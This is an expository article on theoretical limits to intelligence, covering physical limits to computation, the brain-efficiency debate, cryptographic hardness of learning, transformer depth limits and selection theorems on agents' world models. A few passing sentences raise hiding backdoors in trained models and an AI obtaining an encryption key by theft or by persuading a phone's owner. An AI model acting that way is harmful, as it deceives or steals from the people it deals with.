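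*Ultimate physical limits to computation* (Lloyd, 2000) calculates a limit that also applies to reversible computers. In quantum mechanics, a system with average energy E above its lowest possible energy needs at least h/4E seconds to change into a clearly different state, where h is Planck's constant. Converting one kilogram of matter entirely into energy gives 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, so a computer that used all of it could perform at most about 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ elementary steps per second. If it filled one litre, it could store about 10³¹ bits, at a temperature of hundreds of millions of degrees. Even if each of the B200's operations counts as 1,000 elementary steps, Lloyd's limit is about 10³² times the chip's speed.

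### Is the brain close to the limit?

The human brain runs on about 20 watts. With that much power at body temperature, it can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second, however it works. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, claimed in 2021 that the brain is about a million times less efficient than thermodynamics allows. If he is right, AI hardware could still improve enormously after matching the brain's efficiency.

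Jacob Cannell disputes this in *Brain Efficiency*, a post on the forum LessWrong. He argues that a brain-like machine cannot come close to Landauer's limit of kT ln 2 per operation. A bit that has to switch quickly and reliably needs about 1 electronvolt, more than 50 times that limit. A synapse multiplies and adds analogue signals, which takes far more energy than switching a bit, and sending signals along wires takes even more. Cannell concludes that the brain is already near the practical limit. Matching it would then use up most of the possible gains in hardware, so AI would be unlikely to far surpass human ability within days.

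A post by DaemonicSigil, *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, disputes Cannell's physics. A machine can use plenty of energy to store a bit reliably and recover most of that energy when it erases the bit. Moving a bit erases nothing, so thermodynamics sets no minimum energy for it. Cannell replied in the comments that he meant only conventional computers, which do dissipate the full energy of each bit. He agreed that he should have said "limits for conventional computation", and added that reversible computers might never be practical at room temperature.

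A commenter on *Brain Efficiency* pointed out that 10-gigabit Ethernet, which sends data through 100 metres of copper cable, seems to use much less energy per bit per metre than Cannell's formula for wires gives at that voltage. The formula therefore cannot be a law for all wires, though it may still be roughly right for chips, whose wiring is far thinner than a cable.

Two physicists who spoke to the grant-maker Open Philanthropy also doubted that the brain is near the limit. In *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert, who proved the no-free-lunch theorem, notes that a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit along its axon, and he expects this to be very far from the theoretical limit. In *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), Riedel observes that the nerves that tell a leg to kick use far more energy than Landauer's limit requires for such a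 simple message. These are expert judgements about the absolute limit, so they do not refute Cannell's narrower claim about conventional hardware.

Even if the narrower claim is true, it limits AI only if energy per operation is the bottleneck, and Cannell's own figures suggest it isn't. He estimates that about 1,000 graphics chips, together drawing a megawatt, could run 1,000 brain-sized agents if programmers knew the right algorithms. That is 1 kilowatt per agent, which another commenter priced at $2,000 a year, so a 100-megawatt data centre could run 100,000 agents. According to a comment under *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*, the world's entire power supply could run 250 million agents even at 20 kilowatts each, and chip production is the present bottleneck.

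Efficiency is also a poor guide to ability. Birds fly very efficiently, but an aeroplane crosses the Atlantic faster by burning more fuel. A machine could likewise outthink people while using a thousand times the brain's power, and its owners might gladly pay for the electricity. Cannell answers that running a large network faster is harder than running more copies of it, because each step has to move so much data through memory. This is a reasonable point about today's chips, but the difficulty comes from their design.

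Software is the other gap in the argument. An AI that rewrote its own code would not change the efficiency of its hardware, but it might need far fewer operations for the same task. Cannell thinks the brain's software is efficient too, and cites his record of predicting that larger networks would keep improving. He concedes that this part of his case is "softer and less quantitative". Landauer's limit cannot strengthen it, because the limit gives only the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, not the number of bits that must be erased to produce a thought.

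Cannell's analysis therefore gives some reason to doubt that conventional chips will become a million times more efficient than the brain. It does not set a limit on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), because developers can use more power, build more chips or find better algorithms.

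## Which tasks can no learner master in feasible computing time?

A learner might need longer than the age of the universe to find a rule, even with enough examples to identify it, enough memory to store it and plenty of energy. Complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory problems require, gives strong reasons to think that some rules would take any learner that long to find.

### Enough examples, too little time

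Alan Turing described such a task in 1950. He had set up a small program on a computer in Manchester that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the reply to an untried number. *Pseudorandom Functions*, Bogdanov and Rosen's survey of the mathematics later developed on this subject, opens with his challenge.

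A modern version uses a secret key. Suppose a box holds a key of 128 random bits. Each question is also a string of 128 bits, and the box uses the key to compute an answer of 0 or 1. Anyone who knows the key can compute the answers almost instantly, but to everyone else they look like coin tosses. A learner sees some questions with their answers and has to predict the answer to a new question.

Few examples are enough to determine the key. A wrong key gives the right answer to any one question about half the time, so each example eliminates about half of the remaining wrong keys. Of the 2^128 possible keys, about one wrong key is left after 128 examples, and after 150 the chance that any is left is about one in four million.

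The obvious way to find the key is to check every candidate against the examples. At a billion billion keys per second, that would take about 11 trillion years. A 20-bit key would have only 1,048,576 candidates, which a laptop could check in about a second. Each additional bit of key requires only one more example but doubles the search. DES, an American encryption standard from the 1970s, had 56-bit keys, and in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation built a machine that found one in 56 hours.

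There might be a much faster method than trying every key, but we have reason to doubt it, because any such method would also break encryption.

### Turning a learner into a code-breaker

*How to Construct Random Functions* (Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali, 1983) defines what it means for a function's answers to look random. A family of functions, each with its own key, is pseudorandom if anyone with the key can compute the answers efficiently, but no efficient test can distinguish a function with a random key from one that answers each new question by coin toss. The test may base its questions on earlier answers. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the key length.

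Suppose an inventor offers a learner whose design is secret. After seeing a billion questions and answers from a box containing a pseudorandom function, it predicts the answers to new questions correctly 60 per cent of the time. A tester has a box that may contain either a pseudorandom function or coin tosses. The tester trains the learner on a billion of the box's answers, picks 1,000 new questions at random, writes down the learner's predictions and then puts the questions to the box.

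If the box contains the pseudorandom function, about 600 predictions will match. If it contains coin tosses, the earlier answers give no information about the new ones, so about 500 will match, typically give or take 16. The tester can therefore tell the two boxes apart almost every time. But by definition, no efficient test can tell a pseudorandom function from coin tosses, so if the function is pseudorandom, the inventor's learner does not exist.

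Bogdanov and Rosen state the general result. For questions of k bits, a learner that takes t steps and beats guessing by ε yields a test that tells the boxes apart with an advantage of at least

ε − t/2^k.

The advantage is the difference between the test's chances of returning "pseudorandom" for the two kinds of box. The subtracted term accounts for the chance that a new question repeats one from the training data. With 128-bit questions, this term is negligible for any learner that could finish its training.

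The same learner would break a cipher. Alice and Bob share the key. To send a secret bit, Alice picks a random question, looks up the box's answer and flips her bit if the answer is 1. She then sends the question and the resulting bit. If the answers were random, an eavesdropper would learn nothing about the secret bit from the message. An eavesdropper who had trained the learner on messages whose secret bits were known could predict the answer, and so recover Alice's bit, 60 per cent of the time.

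Like Carnot's argument, this one doesn't depend on how the machine works inside. The tester needs only the learner's predictions, and the argument relies on the security of the cipher where Carnot's relies on the second law.

Goldreich and colleagues also proved a converse, so for these functions being unlearnable is equivalent to looking random. In their "query-and-learn" test, a learner queries the function, chooses a new input, and must then say whether a string it receives is the function's output on that input or a random string. If no efficient learner does better than chance, no efficient test of any kind can distinguish the function from a random one.

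### Building an unlearnable function

Goldreich and colleagues built pseudorandom functions from something simpler, a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random string into one twice as long that still looks random. They arranged the generator's outputs in a tree with the key at the root. The generator stretches the key to twice its length, and the two halves of the result go to the left and right branches. The same step then applies to each half, all the way down the tree. A question is a list of turns, so 011 means left, right, right, and the answer is the string at the end of that path. For 128-bit questions the tree has 2^128 endpoints, but finding any one of them takes only 128 uses of the generator.

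To prove that the answers look random, they imagined replacing the tree's strings with truly random ones, one level at a time. If some test could tell the original tree from a completely random one, at least one of these 128 replacements would account for at least 1/128 of the total change in the test's results. The trees just before and after that replacement differ only in whether one level's strings came from the generator or from coin tosses, so the test would also distinguish the generator's output from truly random strings.

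Pseudorandom generators can in turn be built from any one-way function, a function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Bogdanov and Rosen report that pseudorandom functions exist if and only if one-way functions do. If one-way functions don't exist, learning becomes easier, but almost all of modern cryptography is insecure because it needs them.

### Hard in every representation

Some earlier hardness results depended on how the learner had to express its answer. For example, Leonard Pitt and Leslie Valiant proved that learning rules of the form "A and B, or else C and D" is NP-hard, and so very probably infeasible, if the learner must answer with a rule of the same form. But they also found an efficient learner that answers with a different kind of formula. Changing the format removed the obstacle, just as adding a second layer removed the limit on single-layer perceptrons.

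In *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, Kearns and Valiant therefore looked for results they called representation-independent. Such a result holds whatever form the learner's answer takes, as long as the answer yields predictions in a reasonable time. The answer could be a decision tree, a neural network or a computer program.

Their proof treats an eavesdropper, Eve, as a learner. In the RSA cipher, Alice publishes an exponent e and a number N, the product of two secret primes. Anyone can encrypt a number x by raising it to the power e and keeping the remainder after division by N. With N = 33 and e = 3, 5 becomes 26 and 4 becomes 31. Eve can therefore make as many training examples as she likes by encrypting numbers herself and labelling each result "odd" or "even" to match the original number. Here she labels 26 "odd" and 31 "even".

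With N = 33, Eve can list every case. Today N typically has more than 600 digits, so she would have to predict labels for numbers she has never encrypted. Alexi and colleagues had earlier proved that anyone who can do this even slightly better than chance can recover whole messages. An efficient learner for this task would therefore break RSA.

Yet the rule is short. Alice decrypts by raising the encrypted number to a secret power, 7 in the small example. Kearns and Valiant made the rule simpler by adding some powers of the encrypted number to each example, which Eve could have worked out herself. They concluded that, unless RSA is breakable, no learner can efficiently learn Boolean formulas, finite automata (machines with a fixed number of internal states) or threshold circuits of a certain fixed depth, which resemble simple neural networks. Someone who knew the secret could set the weights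 of a network with few layers to decrypt correctly, but no training method could find those weights from examples in feasible time.

Letting a learner ask its own questions sometimes helps. Finite automata are hard to learn from random examples, but Dana Angluin found an efficient algorithm that learns them by asking about strings of its choice. *When Won't Membership Queries Help?*, by Angluin and Michael Kharitonov, shows that such questions do not make it feasible to learn Boolean formulas or constant-depth threshold circuits, under the same assumptions about RSA and related problems.

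### What if the assumption fails?

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would also settle a major open problem in computer science by showing that P is not equal to NP, that is, that some problems whose solutions are easy to check are hard to solve. Many researchers have tried for decades to reverse the leading candidates and failed, which is the evidence that one-way functions exist.

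Some candidates would no longer qualify if a large quantum computer were built. Peter Shor showed in 1994 that such a machine could factor large numbers quickly. It could then quickly solve all three problems on which Kearns and Valiant relied: breaking RSA, factoring a certain kind of number, and recognising which numbers are squares in the arithmetic of remainders.

Their conclusion about threshold circuits could still hold. According to Bogdanov and Rosen, such circuits can also compute pseudorandom functions whose security rests on the difficulty of learning with errors, the problem of solving many linear equations that each contain a small random error. No efficient quantum method for this problem is known. Quantum computers can speed up a search through keys, but only by reducing the number of tries to about its square root, so doubling the key length restores the original difficulty.

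A learner that succeeded at one of these tasks would refute the assumption. Bogdanov and Rosen recommend that anyone who claims to have an algorithm for learning some class of functions test it on the supposed pseudorandom functions in that class.

### The hardest rules in a class

The class of Boolean formulas includes both a doctor's checklist and formulas for decrypting RSA. When computer scientists call this class hard to learn, they mean that no efficient algorithm learns every formula in it. An algorithm could fail on the decryption formulas and still learn every formula a hospital needs.

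A learner fails on nearly every function in a pseudorandom family, but this difficulty depends on someone choosing the function's key at random and keeping it secret. There is no evidence that the rules of grammar or protein folding contain a hidden key of this kind, and learned systems already do well at both.

Researchers have also found classes too simple to hide a key. Bogdanov and Rosen note that if a class has an efficient learner, it cannot contain pseudorandom functions, by the same reduction in reverse. Single-layer perceptrons can be learned efficiently. So can moderately sized formulas that are true when at least one of several combinations of simple conditions holds, provided that the learner can choose which inputs to query and all inputs are equally likely.

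The Ingenia theorem is a claimed proof that learning cannot feasibly produce human-like AI. It raises the same question of whether the real task is one of the hard cases.

### Limits that need no assumption

The hierarchy theorems prove that some problems require more time or memory than others, without assuming that any particular problem is hard. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the version for time in 1965. It implies, for example, that some programs can solve problems in n³ steps that no program can solve in n² steps, where n is the length of the input.

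The proof constructs such a problem. The task is to say whether a given program, whose text is n characters long, answers "no" within n² steps when it receives its own text as input. Suppose some program always solved this task within n² steps, and suppose it is given its own text. If it answers "yes", it is wrong, because it did not answer "no". If it answers "no", it is wrong, because it did answer "no" in time. A slower program can solve the task by running the given program for n² steps and checking whether it answers "no". A similar trick defeats any predictor with a sequence in which each term is the opposite of the predictor's guess.

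This theorem applies to learned and hand-written programs alike, but the problem in its proof is of no practical interest. Theorists have connected a few recognisable problems to that problem. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein showed in 1981 that choosing the best move in a version of chess on an n × n board takes exponential time as n grows. Their result does not apply to the ordinary board, which has a fixed size, and AlphaZero reached superhuman strength there without finding the best move every time.

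The space hierarchy theorem does the same for memory. *Trade-Offs Between Tasks Induced by Capacity Constraints Bound the Scope of Intelligence* (Turner, Arumugam and colleagues) cites it to argue that a system with less capacity can solve a narrower range of tasks. The paper gives the example of an agent that can remember only two symbols and so cannot detect the pattern in AABAAB, which requires three. For tasks of that kind, counting states gives a limit directly. The paper derives its own results from information theory. For example, an agent that must go left for one reward and right for another needs 1 bit to switch between them, and with less it has to compromise.

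### A limit on one pass through a transformer

Other recent theorems apply only to transformers, the network design behind today's language models. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers. Each layer can combine information from many positions at once, but the number of layers limits how long a chain of steps the transformer can compute when each step depends on the one before.

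A model reads a list of moves that rearrange five cups and has to report the final arrangement. Each move is one of the 60 rearrangements that someone can make by repeatedly cycling three cups at a time. Someone who tracks the cups after every move can do this easily for a list of any length. If a standard conjecture is true, a transformer with a fixed number of layers that answers in a single pass cannot do it for lists beyond some length.

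*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys proofs that, with realistic numerical precision, one pass of a fixed-depth transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC0. These are the problems that circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can solve using AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. The class is fairly powerful, and *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) notes that it includes multiplication, division and sorting. The cups problem lies outside TC0 only if TC0 is smaller than another class, NC1. Most experts believe it is, but nobody has proved even that TC0 is smaller than the class of all problems solvable in polynomial time.

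A model can overcome this limit by writing out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. It writes down the arrangement after each move and reads it back on the next pass. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that an idealised transformer allowed a polynomial number of steps can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. If the number of steps grows only logarithmically with the input length, the transformer still can't solve problems outside TC0.

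More layers also help. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, showed that the number of layers only needs to grow with the logarithm of the input length to solve problems like the cups. They calculated that 32 layers are enough for sequences of up to 107 symbols, and 80 layers for up to 440,000. Fixed depth is still a limit, but an 80-layer model with the right weights could follow the cups through hundreds of thousands of moves in one pass. Extra blank tokens, by contrast, don't let a fixed-depth transformer solve problems outside TC0, according to *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025), although repeating its layers as well considerably extends what it can solve.

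*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when someone erases or replaces a model's written steps before it answers. If what remains doesn't depend on what the model wrote, the answer comes from a fixed number of passes, so its accuracy cannot exceed that of the best shallow circuit. For long lists of cup moves, that limit is 1 in 60, the same as guessing. In the experiments, small transformers that wrote out the steps solved lists of up to 128 moves without error, but fell to chance when the researchers erased the steps.

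On the mathematics tests MATH-500 and AIME, erasing the steps lowered the accuracy of open-weight models by between 52 and 82 percentage points, while shuffling the sentences lowered it only a little. But nobody knows the highest accuracy a transformer could reach on these tests in one pass, so the losses do not prove that it could never answer the questions that way. They may also reflect how the models were trained. The theorem holds for every transformer, however it was trained, but a recurrent network, which updates a stored state after each symbol, can follow the cups without writing anything down.

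Chain-of-thought reasoning does not remove the cryptographic limit. A model that writes a polynomial number of steps is still an efficient learner, so it cannot predict a pseudorandom function better than chance. If it has the key, however, it can calculate every answer correctly step by step.

### Which real tasks are covered?

The clearest example is breaking sound encryption without the key. The same reasoning applies to predicting the output of a well-designed cryptographic random number generator and to forging the tags that prove who sent a message. If a forger cannot distinguish the function that computes a 128-bit tag from a random one, each attempt has about a 1 in 2^128 chance of success. Researchers have also applied this mathematics to hiding backdoors in trained models.

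Nobody has shown that success in medicine, engineering, persuasion or scientific research requires solving a problem of this kind. These fields may contain hard problems, but a system can often do well by finding approximate answers or choosing an easier route to the same goal.

Even for encryption, the theorem assumes that the learner has access to the secret only through the cipher's inputs and outputs. An AI that cannot break AES, today's standard cipher, might still read encrypted messages by stealing the key from a phone or persuading the phone's owner to hand it over.

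## What must every sufficiently capable agent have learned?

If nobody can decrypt AES messages without the key, then a system that reliably reads them must have the key or get the messages themselves some other way. In general, if nothing can do a task without X, then any system that does the task must have X. A selection theorem is a proof of this kind, showing that any system that performs well enough on a family of tasks must have a certain internal property. It is called a selection theorem because a process that selects systems for good performance, such as training or evolution, also selects for whatever good performance requires.

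Touchette and Lloyd's theorem lets us infer, from a fall in entropy, the minimum number of bits of information that a controller must have. Other selection theorems identify what the information is about. Most recent ones concern a world model, which approximates the probabilities with which actions change the state of the environment. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that intelligent behaviour doesn't need a world model, because the world is its own best model and an agent can keep looking at it. Engineers have since trained many capable agents without building in a model, and selection theorems address whether such agents learn one anyway.

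### Every good regulator

The best-known claim of this kind is the title of a 1970 paper by Roger Conant and Ashby, *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. Their regulator responds to the state of a system with an action, and the state and action together determine an outcome. A regulator is good if it makes the entropy of the outcome as low as possible.

They proved that the simplest such regulator always takes the same action in the same state. Suppose that in one state a regulator sometimes brings about outcome A and sometimes outcome B, and that A is at least as common as B overall. If it always brought about A in that state, A would become more common and B rarer, which would lower the entropy of the outcomes. A good regulator therefore brings about only one outcome in each state. It might still alternate between two actions that lead to that outcome, but a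 simpler regulator would stick to one of them.

A regulator that takes one action in each state defines a mapping from states to actions, and Conant and Ashby called this mapping a model of the system. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, object that the mapping can be constant. In the errand example, someone who always stays at home is a perfect regulator by this standard, and staying at home counts as a model of the weather. The regulator in the theorem also sees the state before it acts, so it never has to remember or predict anything.

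The internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved for linear systems in 1976, uses "model" in a more demanding sense. Suppose a car's cruise control opens the throttle by one extra unit for every km/h the car is below its set speed. On a long hill that calls for five extra units, the car settles at 5 km/h below the set speed, because without an error there would be no extra throttle. Making the controller ten times more sensitive reduces the error to 0.5 km/h, but no increase in sensitivity removes it. A controller that adds up past errors can hold the five extra units after the error has gone. Its running total stays constant without further input, as the slope does, so it is a simple model of the disturbance. Similarly, a controller needs an internal oscillator with the same frequency as a steady vibration to cancel it completely. The principle applies only to controllers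 that must remove the error entirely, even if the system's properties shift slightly.

### Goals instead of entropy

Richens and his colleagues at Google DeepMind replaced low entropy with success at many goals. Their world has a finite number of states and at least two actions. The probability P that an action a in state s leads to state s′ depends only on a, s and s′, and never changes. The agent always sees the current state, and some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other. A world model here is a list of estimates of all these probabilities, with a known maximum error.

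A simple goal is to reach a certain state, or take a certain action there, now, at the next step or eventually. Simple goals combine into sequences, and a goal can offer a choice between sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to carry out a series of repair steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth n of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

The failure rate δ measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible agent, which knows all the probabilities. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. If the best robot would succeed 60 per cent of the time and δ is 0.1, this robot must succeed at least 54 per cent of the time. These conditions don't depend on how the agent works or was trained.

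### Reading a model from an agent's choices

Suppose that pressing a button in a room opens a door with probability P, and an examiner wants to find out whether an agent knows P. The examiner sets a goal that the agent can meet in either of two ways. The agent first raises one arm, then presses the button 50 times. If it raised its left arm, it succeeds if the door opens at most k times, and if it raised its right arm, it succeeds if the door opens more than k times. After each press, the agent has to return to the room before pressing again. It can always get back eventually in this kind of world, so its best chance of success depends only on P.

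The arm that the agent raises first shows which result it is betting on. If P is 0.5 and k is 10, the door will almost certainly open more than 10 times, so a capable agent raises its right arm. If k is 40, it raises its left. As the examiner increases k from 0 to 50, the agent switches arms at around 25, so the examiner estimates P as 25/50. Repeating this for every combination of state, action and resulting state yields a complete world model.

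An imperfect agent may switch slightly too early or too late. Richens and colleagues proved that the estimate still satisfies

|estimate − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

Fifty attempts make a goal of depth 101, because each attempt involves two subgoals and the choice of arm adds one more. For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most √(0.5/90), or about 0.075. The formula gives these limits for some other cases:

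| P | Failure rate δ | Depth n | Maximum error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 101 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 101 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 10,001 | 0.022 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 101 | 0.0047 |

The formula has to hold for every P and every failure rate, so it is loose in many cases. In the door example, the chance that the door opens more than 24 times is 55.6 per cent. An agent with a failure rate of 0.1 can't bet against this, because the other bet wins only 44.4 per cent of the time and the agent must win at least 50 per cent. At k = 25 the two chances are reversed. The agent must therefore switch bets at exactly 25, which is possible only if P lies between about 0.485 and 0.515.

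The last row of the table concerns an event that happens once in a thousand attempts. An error of 0.0047 is small in absolute terms but almost five times P, so an agent can meet the standard while treating the event as impossible. Richens and colleagues note that agents need not learn such rare transitions. This is a serious gap for anyone who hopes to check what an agent knows about accidents.

Planning works out a policy from a model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning works out a goal from a policy and a model. This procedure covers the remaining case, working out the model from the policy and the goals.

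### Agents that look only one step ahead

Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent can be perfect at one-step goals without a world model. Consider two worlds in which the agent's actions make no difference. In one, a light comes on at the next step 10 per cent of the time, and in the other 90 per cent. An agent that always presses the same button is optimal for every one-step goal in both worlds, since no other button would do better, so nobody could learn from its behaviour how often the light comes on.

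If goals can have several steps, the examiner can have the agent bet on how often the light will come on in 50 attempts. The right bet differs between the two worlds, even though the agent still can't influence the light. So the theorem depends on goals that reward the agent for knowing each probability, and less on long-term planning than it might seem.

This makes the result less surprising, because an agent that bets correctly on every transition in its world must have the information needed to place those bets. But the theorem shows how few kinds of goal are enough, and it turns a general statement about competence into a calculable limit on error. The proof uses only about one goal for each value of k and each transition. A world with 20 states and 5 actions has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transitions, so 50 attempts at each take about 100,000 goals. An agent that does well on these has enough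 information, in principle, to plan for any other goal in that world.

### Twenty states and five actions

To test a simplified version of the procedure, Richens and colleagues generated a random world of this size, in which each action could lead to at most five states. They gave agents between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience, with ten agents for each amount, and then recovered the transition probabilities from the agents' choices. The average errors for some of the settings were:

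| Steps of experience | Goal depth 10 | Goal depth 50 | Goal depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Each action had at most five possible results, so their probabilities averaged at least 0.2. An error of 0.155 is large by comparison, and one of 0.031 is fairly small. Deeper goals hardly improved the estimates from agents with little experience, because the questions could reveal only what the agents had learned.

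Every agent failed completely at some goals, so its worst-case failure rate was 1, and the theorem guarantees nothing in that case. The average error still fell at about the rate in the theorem as agents became able to handle deeper goals, so the procedure can work on agents that break its main assumption.

But these agents planned with an explicit model they had learned from experience. The experiment shows that an examiner who sees only an agent's choices can recover a model the agent already has. It does not test whether an agent trained without a model acquires one.

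### Random choices and hidden states

The theorem covers only agents that always make the same choice in the same situation. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended it to agents that choose at random, provided their failure rate is below one half. An agent that decides each bet by tossing a coin gets at least half of the best possible success rate without knowing anything, so a weaker requirement would include it. The guarantee for agents that meet the requirement is also looser. For 50 attempts, P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the maximum error is about 0.12 instead of 0.075.

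Cifuentes also found simpler questions, in which each goal offers only two sequences, such as one success or a run of failures. The goal with 50 attempts is a choice among a vast number of sequences, one for each order in which successes and failures can occur. If P is 0.3, a perfect agent prefers three failures in a row (34 per cent) to one success (30 per cent), but prefers one success to four failures in a row (24 per cent). An examiner who sees these two choices can conclude that P lies between 0.276 and 0.318. With longer runs, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, whereas in the original theorem it can shrink as slowly as 1/√n.

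Another extension covers agents that can't see the state of the world. Even if every state looks the same to the agent, a low failure rate still implies that it has the transition probabilities. Cifuentes explains that because the goals have no deadline, an agent that wanders at random will eventually enter the right room and press the button 50 times. It doesn't have to know where it is, and may achieve the goal without noticing. Only the first decision, when the agent bets on a result, requires knowledge.

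The result depends on goals that refer to the hidden states. If goals refer only to what the agent observes, and all hidden states look the same to it, an agent can be optimal without knowing anything about those states. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for taking too long might make the theorem false. Real tasks nearly always have deadlines, so this extension covers less than its title suggests.

### Can an imperfect agent keep up?

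The original theorem implies that if an agent maintains any fixed failure rate below 1 on sufficiently deep goals, it must have an arbitrarily accurate model. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, cast doubt on whether such agents exist. They prove that an imperfect agent that chooses deterministically, based only on the current state and the goal, will exceed any given failure rate below 1 on some sufficiently deep goal.

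This can happen because errors compound. An agent that has 99 per cent of the best possible chance at each subgoal in a series has 37 per cent of the best possible chance of completing 100 of them, and less than 1 per cent of the best possible chance of completing 500. The third row of the table has a failure rate of 0.9 at depth 10,001. An agent could easily meet that standard at depth 100 but miss it completely at depth 1,000.

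Lu and colleagues therefore test each transition separately. An agent might know exactly how the button affects the door and nothing about the lift, and a guarantee for the door shouldn't depend on the agent's performance with the lift. They ask the agent to choose between exactly r successes and exactly r + 1. For 50 attempts, P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, their formula gives a maximum error of about 0.044. However, their algorithm certifies a transition by comparing the agent's choices with the true value of P, which the examiner must already know. The method can therefore check an agent's knowledge only against known facts.

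*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) instead measures the agent's average performance over the test questions, and allows random choices. The proof limits how often an agent can choose the worse bet. If one bet wins 70 per cent of the time and the other 30, an agent that wins 63 per cent of the time, 10 per cent below the best rate, must choose the worse bet 17.5 per cent of the time. When the two bets are almost equally good, the agent can choose either without losing much, so those questions reveal little about what it has learned.

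An average requirement is easier to meet and to measure, but it guarantees less. For 50 attempts and an average shortfall of 10 per cent, the main terms of Nayebi's bound on the average error add up to about 0.39. By comparison, guessing 0.5 every time gives an error of at most 0.5. With 5,000 attempts and a shortfall of 1 per cent, the bound falls to about 0.04. More attempts alone can't bring it to zero, because an agent may do well on average while knowing nothing about a small share of the transitions.

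### Causes and counterfactuals

In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved an earlier selection theorem for agents that must cope with changes to their environment rather than with new goals. If an agent has low regret under a large enough set of these changes, it must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment, which specifies what depends on what.

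Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to changed environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. Suppose a building's state includes whether there is a fire and whether the alarm is ringing. An agent that knows the transition probabilities knows how often the two occur together after each of its actions, which is enough to plan for any goal in that building. It may still not know whether fires set off the alarm or the alarm starts fires, and it needs to know this to keep working after someone disconnects the alarm.

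Nayebi proves that even a perfect list of transition probabilities does not, in general, determine counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. For example, half of all patients might recover with a treatment and half without it. The treatment may do nothing, so that the same patients would recover either way, or it may cure everyone who would otherwise have stayed ill and prevent everyone else from recovering. The probabilities are the same in both cases, but a patient who recovered after treatment would have recovered without it only in the first case. Performance on goals of the kind Richens and colleagues use can't show that an agent knows whether the patient would have recovered without treatment, and an agent can perform perfectly without knowing this.

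### What must an agent remember?

When an agent can't see everything, Nayebi's theorems concern its memory. The test questions are about future observations, such as whether a lamp will light up if the agent presses a certain switch. If two past experiences lead to clearly different answers, an agent that does well on these questions must store the two experiences as different memories. Good performance on goals about observations can't reveal which hidden world is real, because different hidden worlds can produce exactly the same observations. This doesn't contradict Cifuentes, whose goals refer to the hidden states themselves.

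In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Yamin, Deka and colleagues prove a similar result for an agent that works in several environments without being told which one it is in. Suppose two environments look the same at some point but require different actions there. The agent's action depends only on its memory and its goal. If it acts correctly 90 per cent of the time in each environment, someone who could read its memory could tell the environments apart at least 90 per cent of the time by checking which action the memory leads to.

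To test this, Yamin and colleagues built a small grid world with a corridor that leads to a fork. The agent's goal is to reach the end of either the upper or the lower arm. In half of the episodes, the controls for moving up and down are swapped, and the agent can find this out only by trying them. Agents without memory reached the right end 19 per cent of the time, below the 50 per cent they could have achieved by always committing to one arm. Agents that saw their last few steps succeeded 88 per cent of the time, and two types of agent with recurrent memory succeeded 75 and 78 per cent of the time.

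The researchers then trained a simple classifier to tell from an agent's internal state whether the controls were swapped. On the agent's first arrival at the fork, the classifier did no better than chance, because the corridor gives no evidence either way. On later visits it was right at least 97 per cent of the time for agents with memory, but still at chance for those without. A small network could also use the memory of one type of recurrent agent to predict where the next move from the fork would lead. Its error rate was 17 per cent, compared with 46 per cent for always guessing the most common result.

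These agents started without a correct model of the controls, so they tried an arm, saw what happened and remembered it. In Richens and colleagues' questions, the agent must bet with its first action, before it can experiment. Brooks's argument therefore survives in a limited form. An agent that can look and try things out first may start with little knowledge of its environment, provided it remembers what it discovers for as long as that matters.

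### One reward instead of many goals

An agent with a single fixed purpose reveals much less about its world than one that accepts many goals. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) studied agents that maximise one reward. If such an agent has 5 actions in each of 20 states, there are 5^20 possible policies, so its choice of policy carries at most 20 log₂ 5, or about 46, bits of information about the world.

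An optimal policy reaches this maximum if all sets of transition probabilities are equally likely at the outset and the reward isn't the same everywhere. Nothing then distinguishes the five actions in a state beforehand, so each is equally likely to be best, whatever is best in the other states. But 46 bits are far too few to specify 2,000 probabilities with any accuracy. These theorems don't rule out a chess program or a thermostat that is excellent at its task but contains no model that would support other tasks.

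### Is the model inside the agent?

When an agent bets correctly with its first action, the information it needs must already be in its parameters or its input. The examiner calculates the world model from the agent's choices alone, so by the data processing inequality, the agent must contain at least as much information about the world as the examiner recovers.

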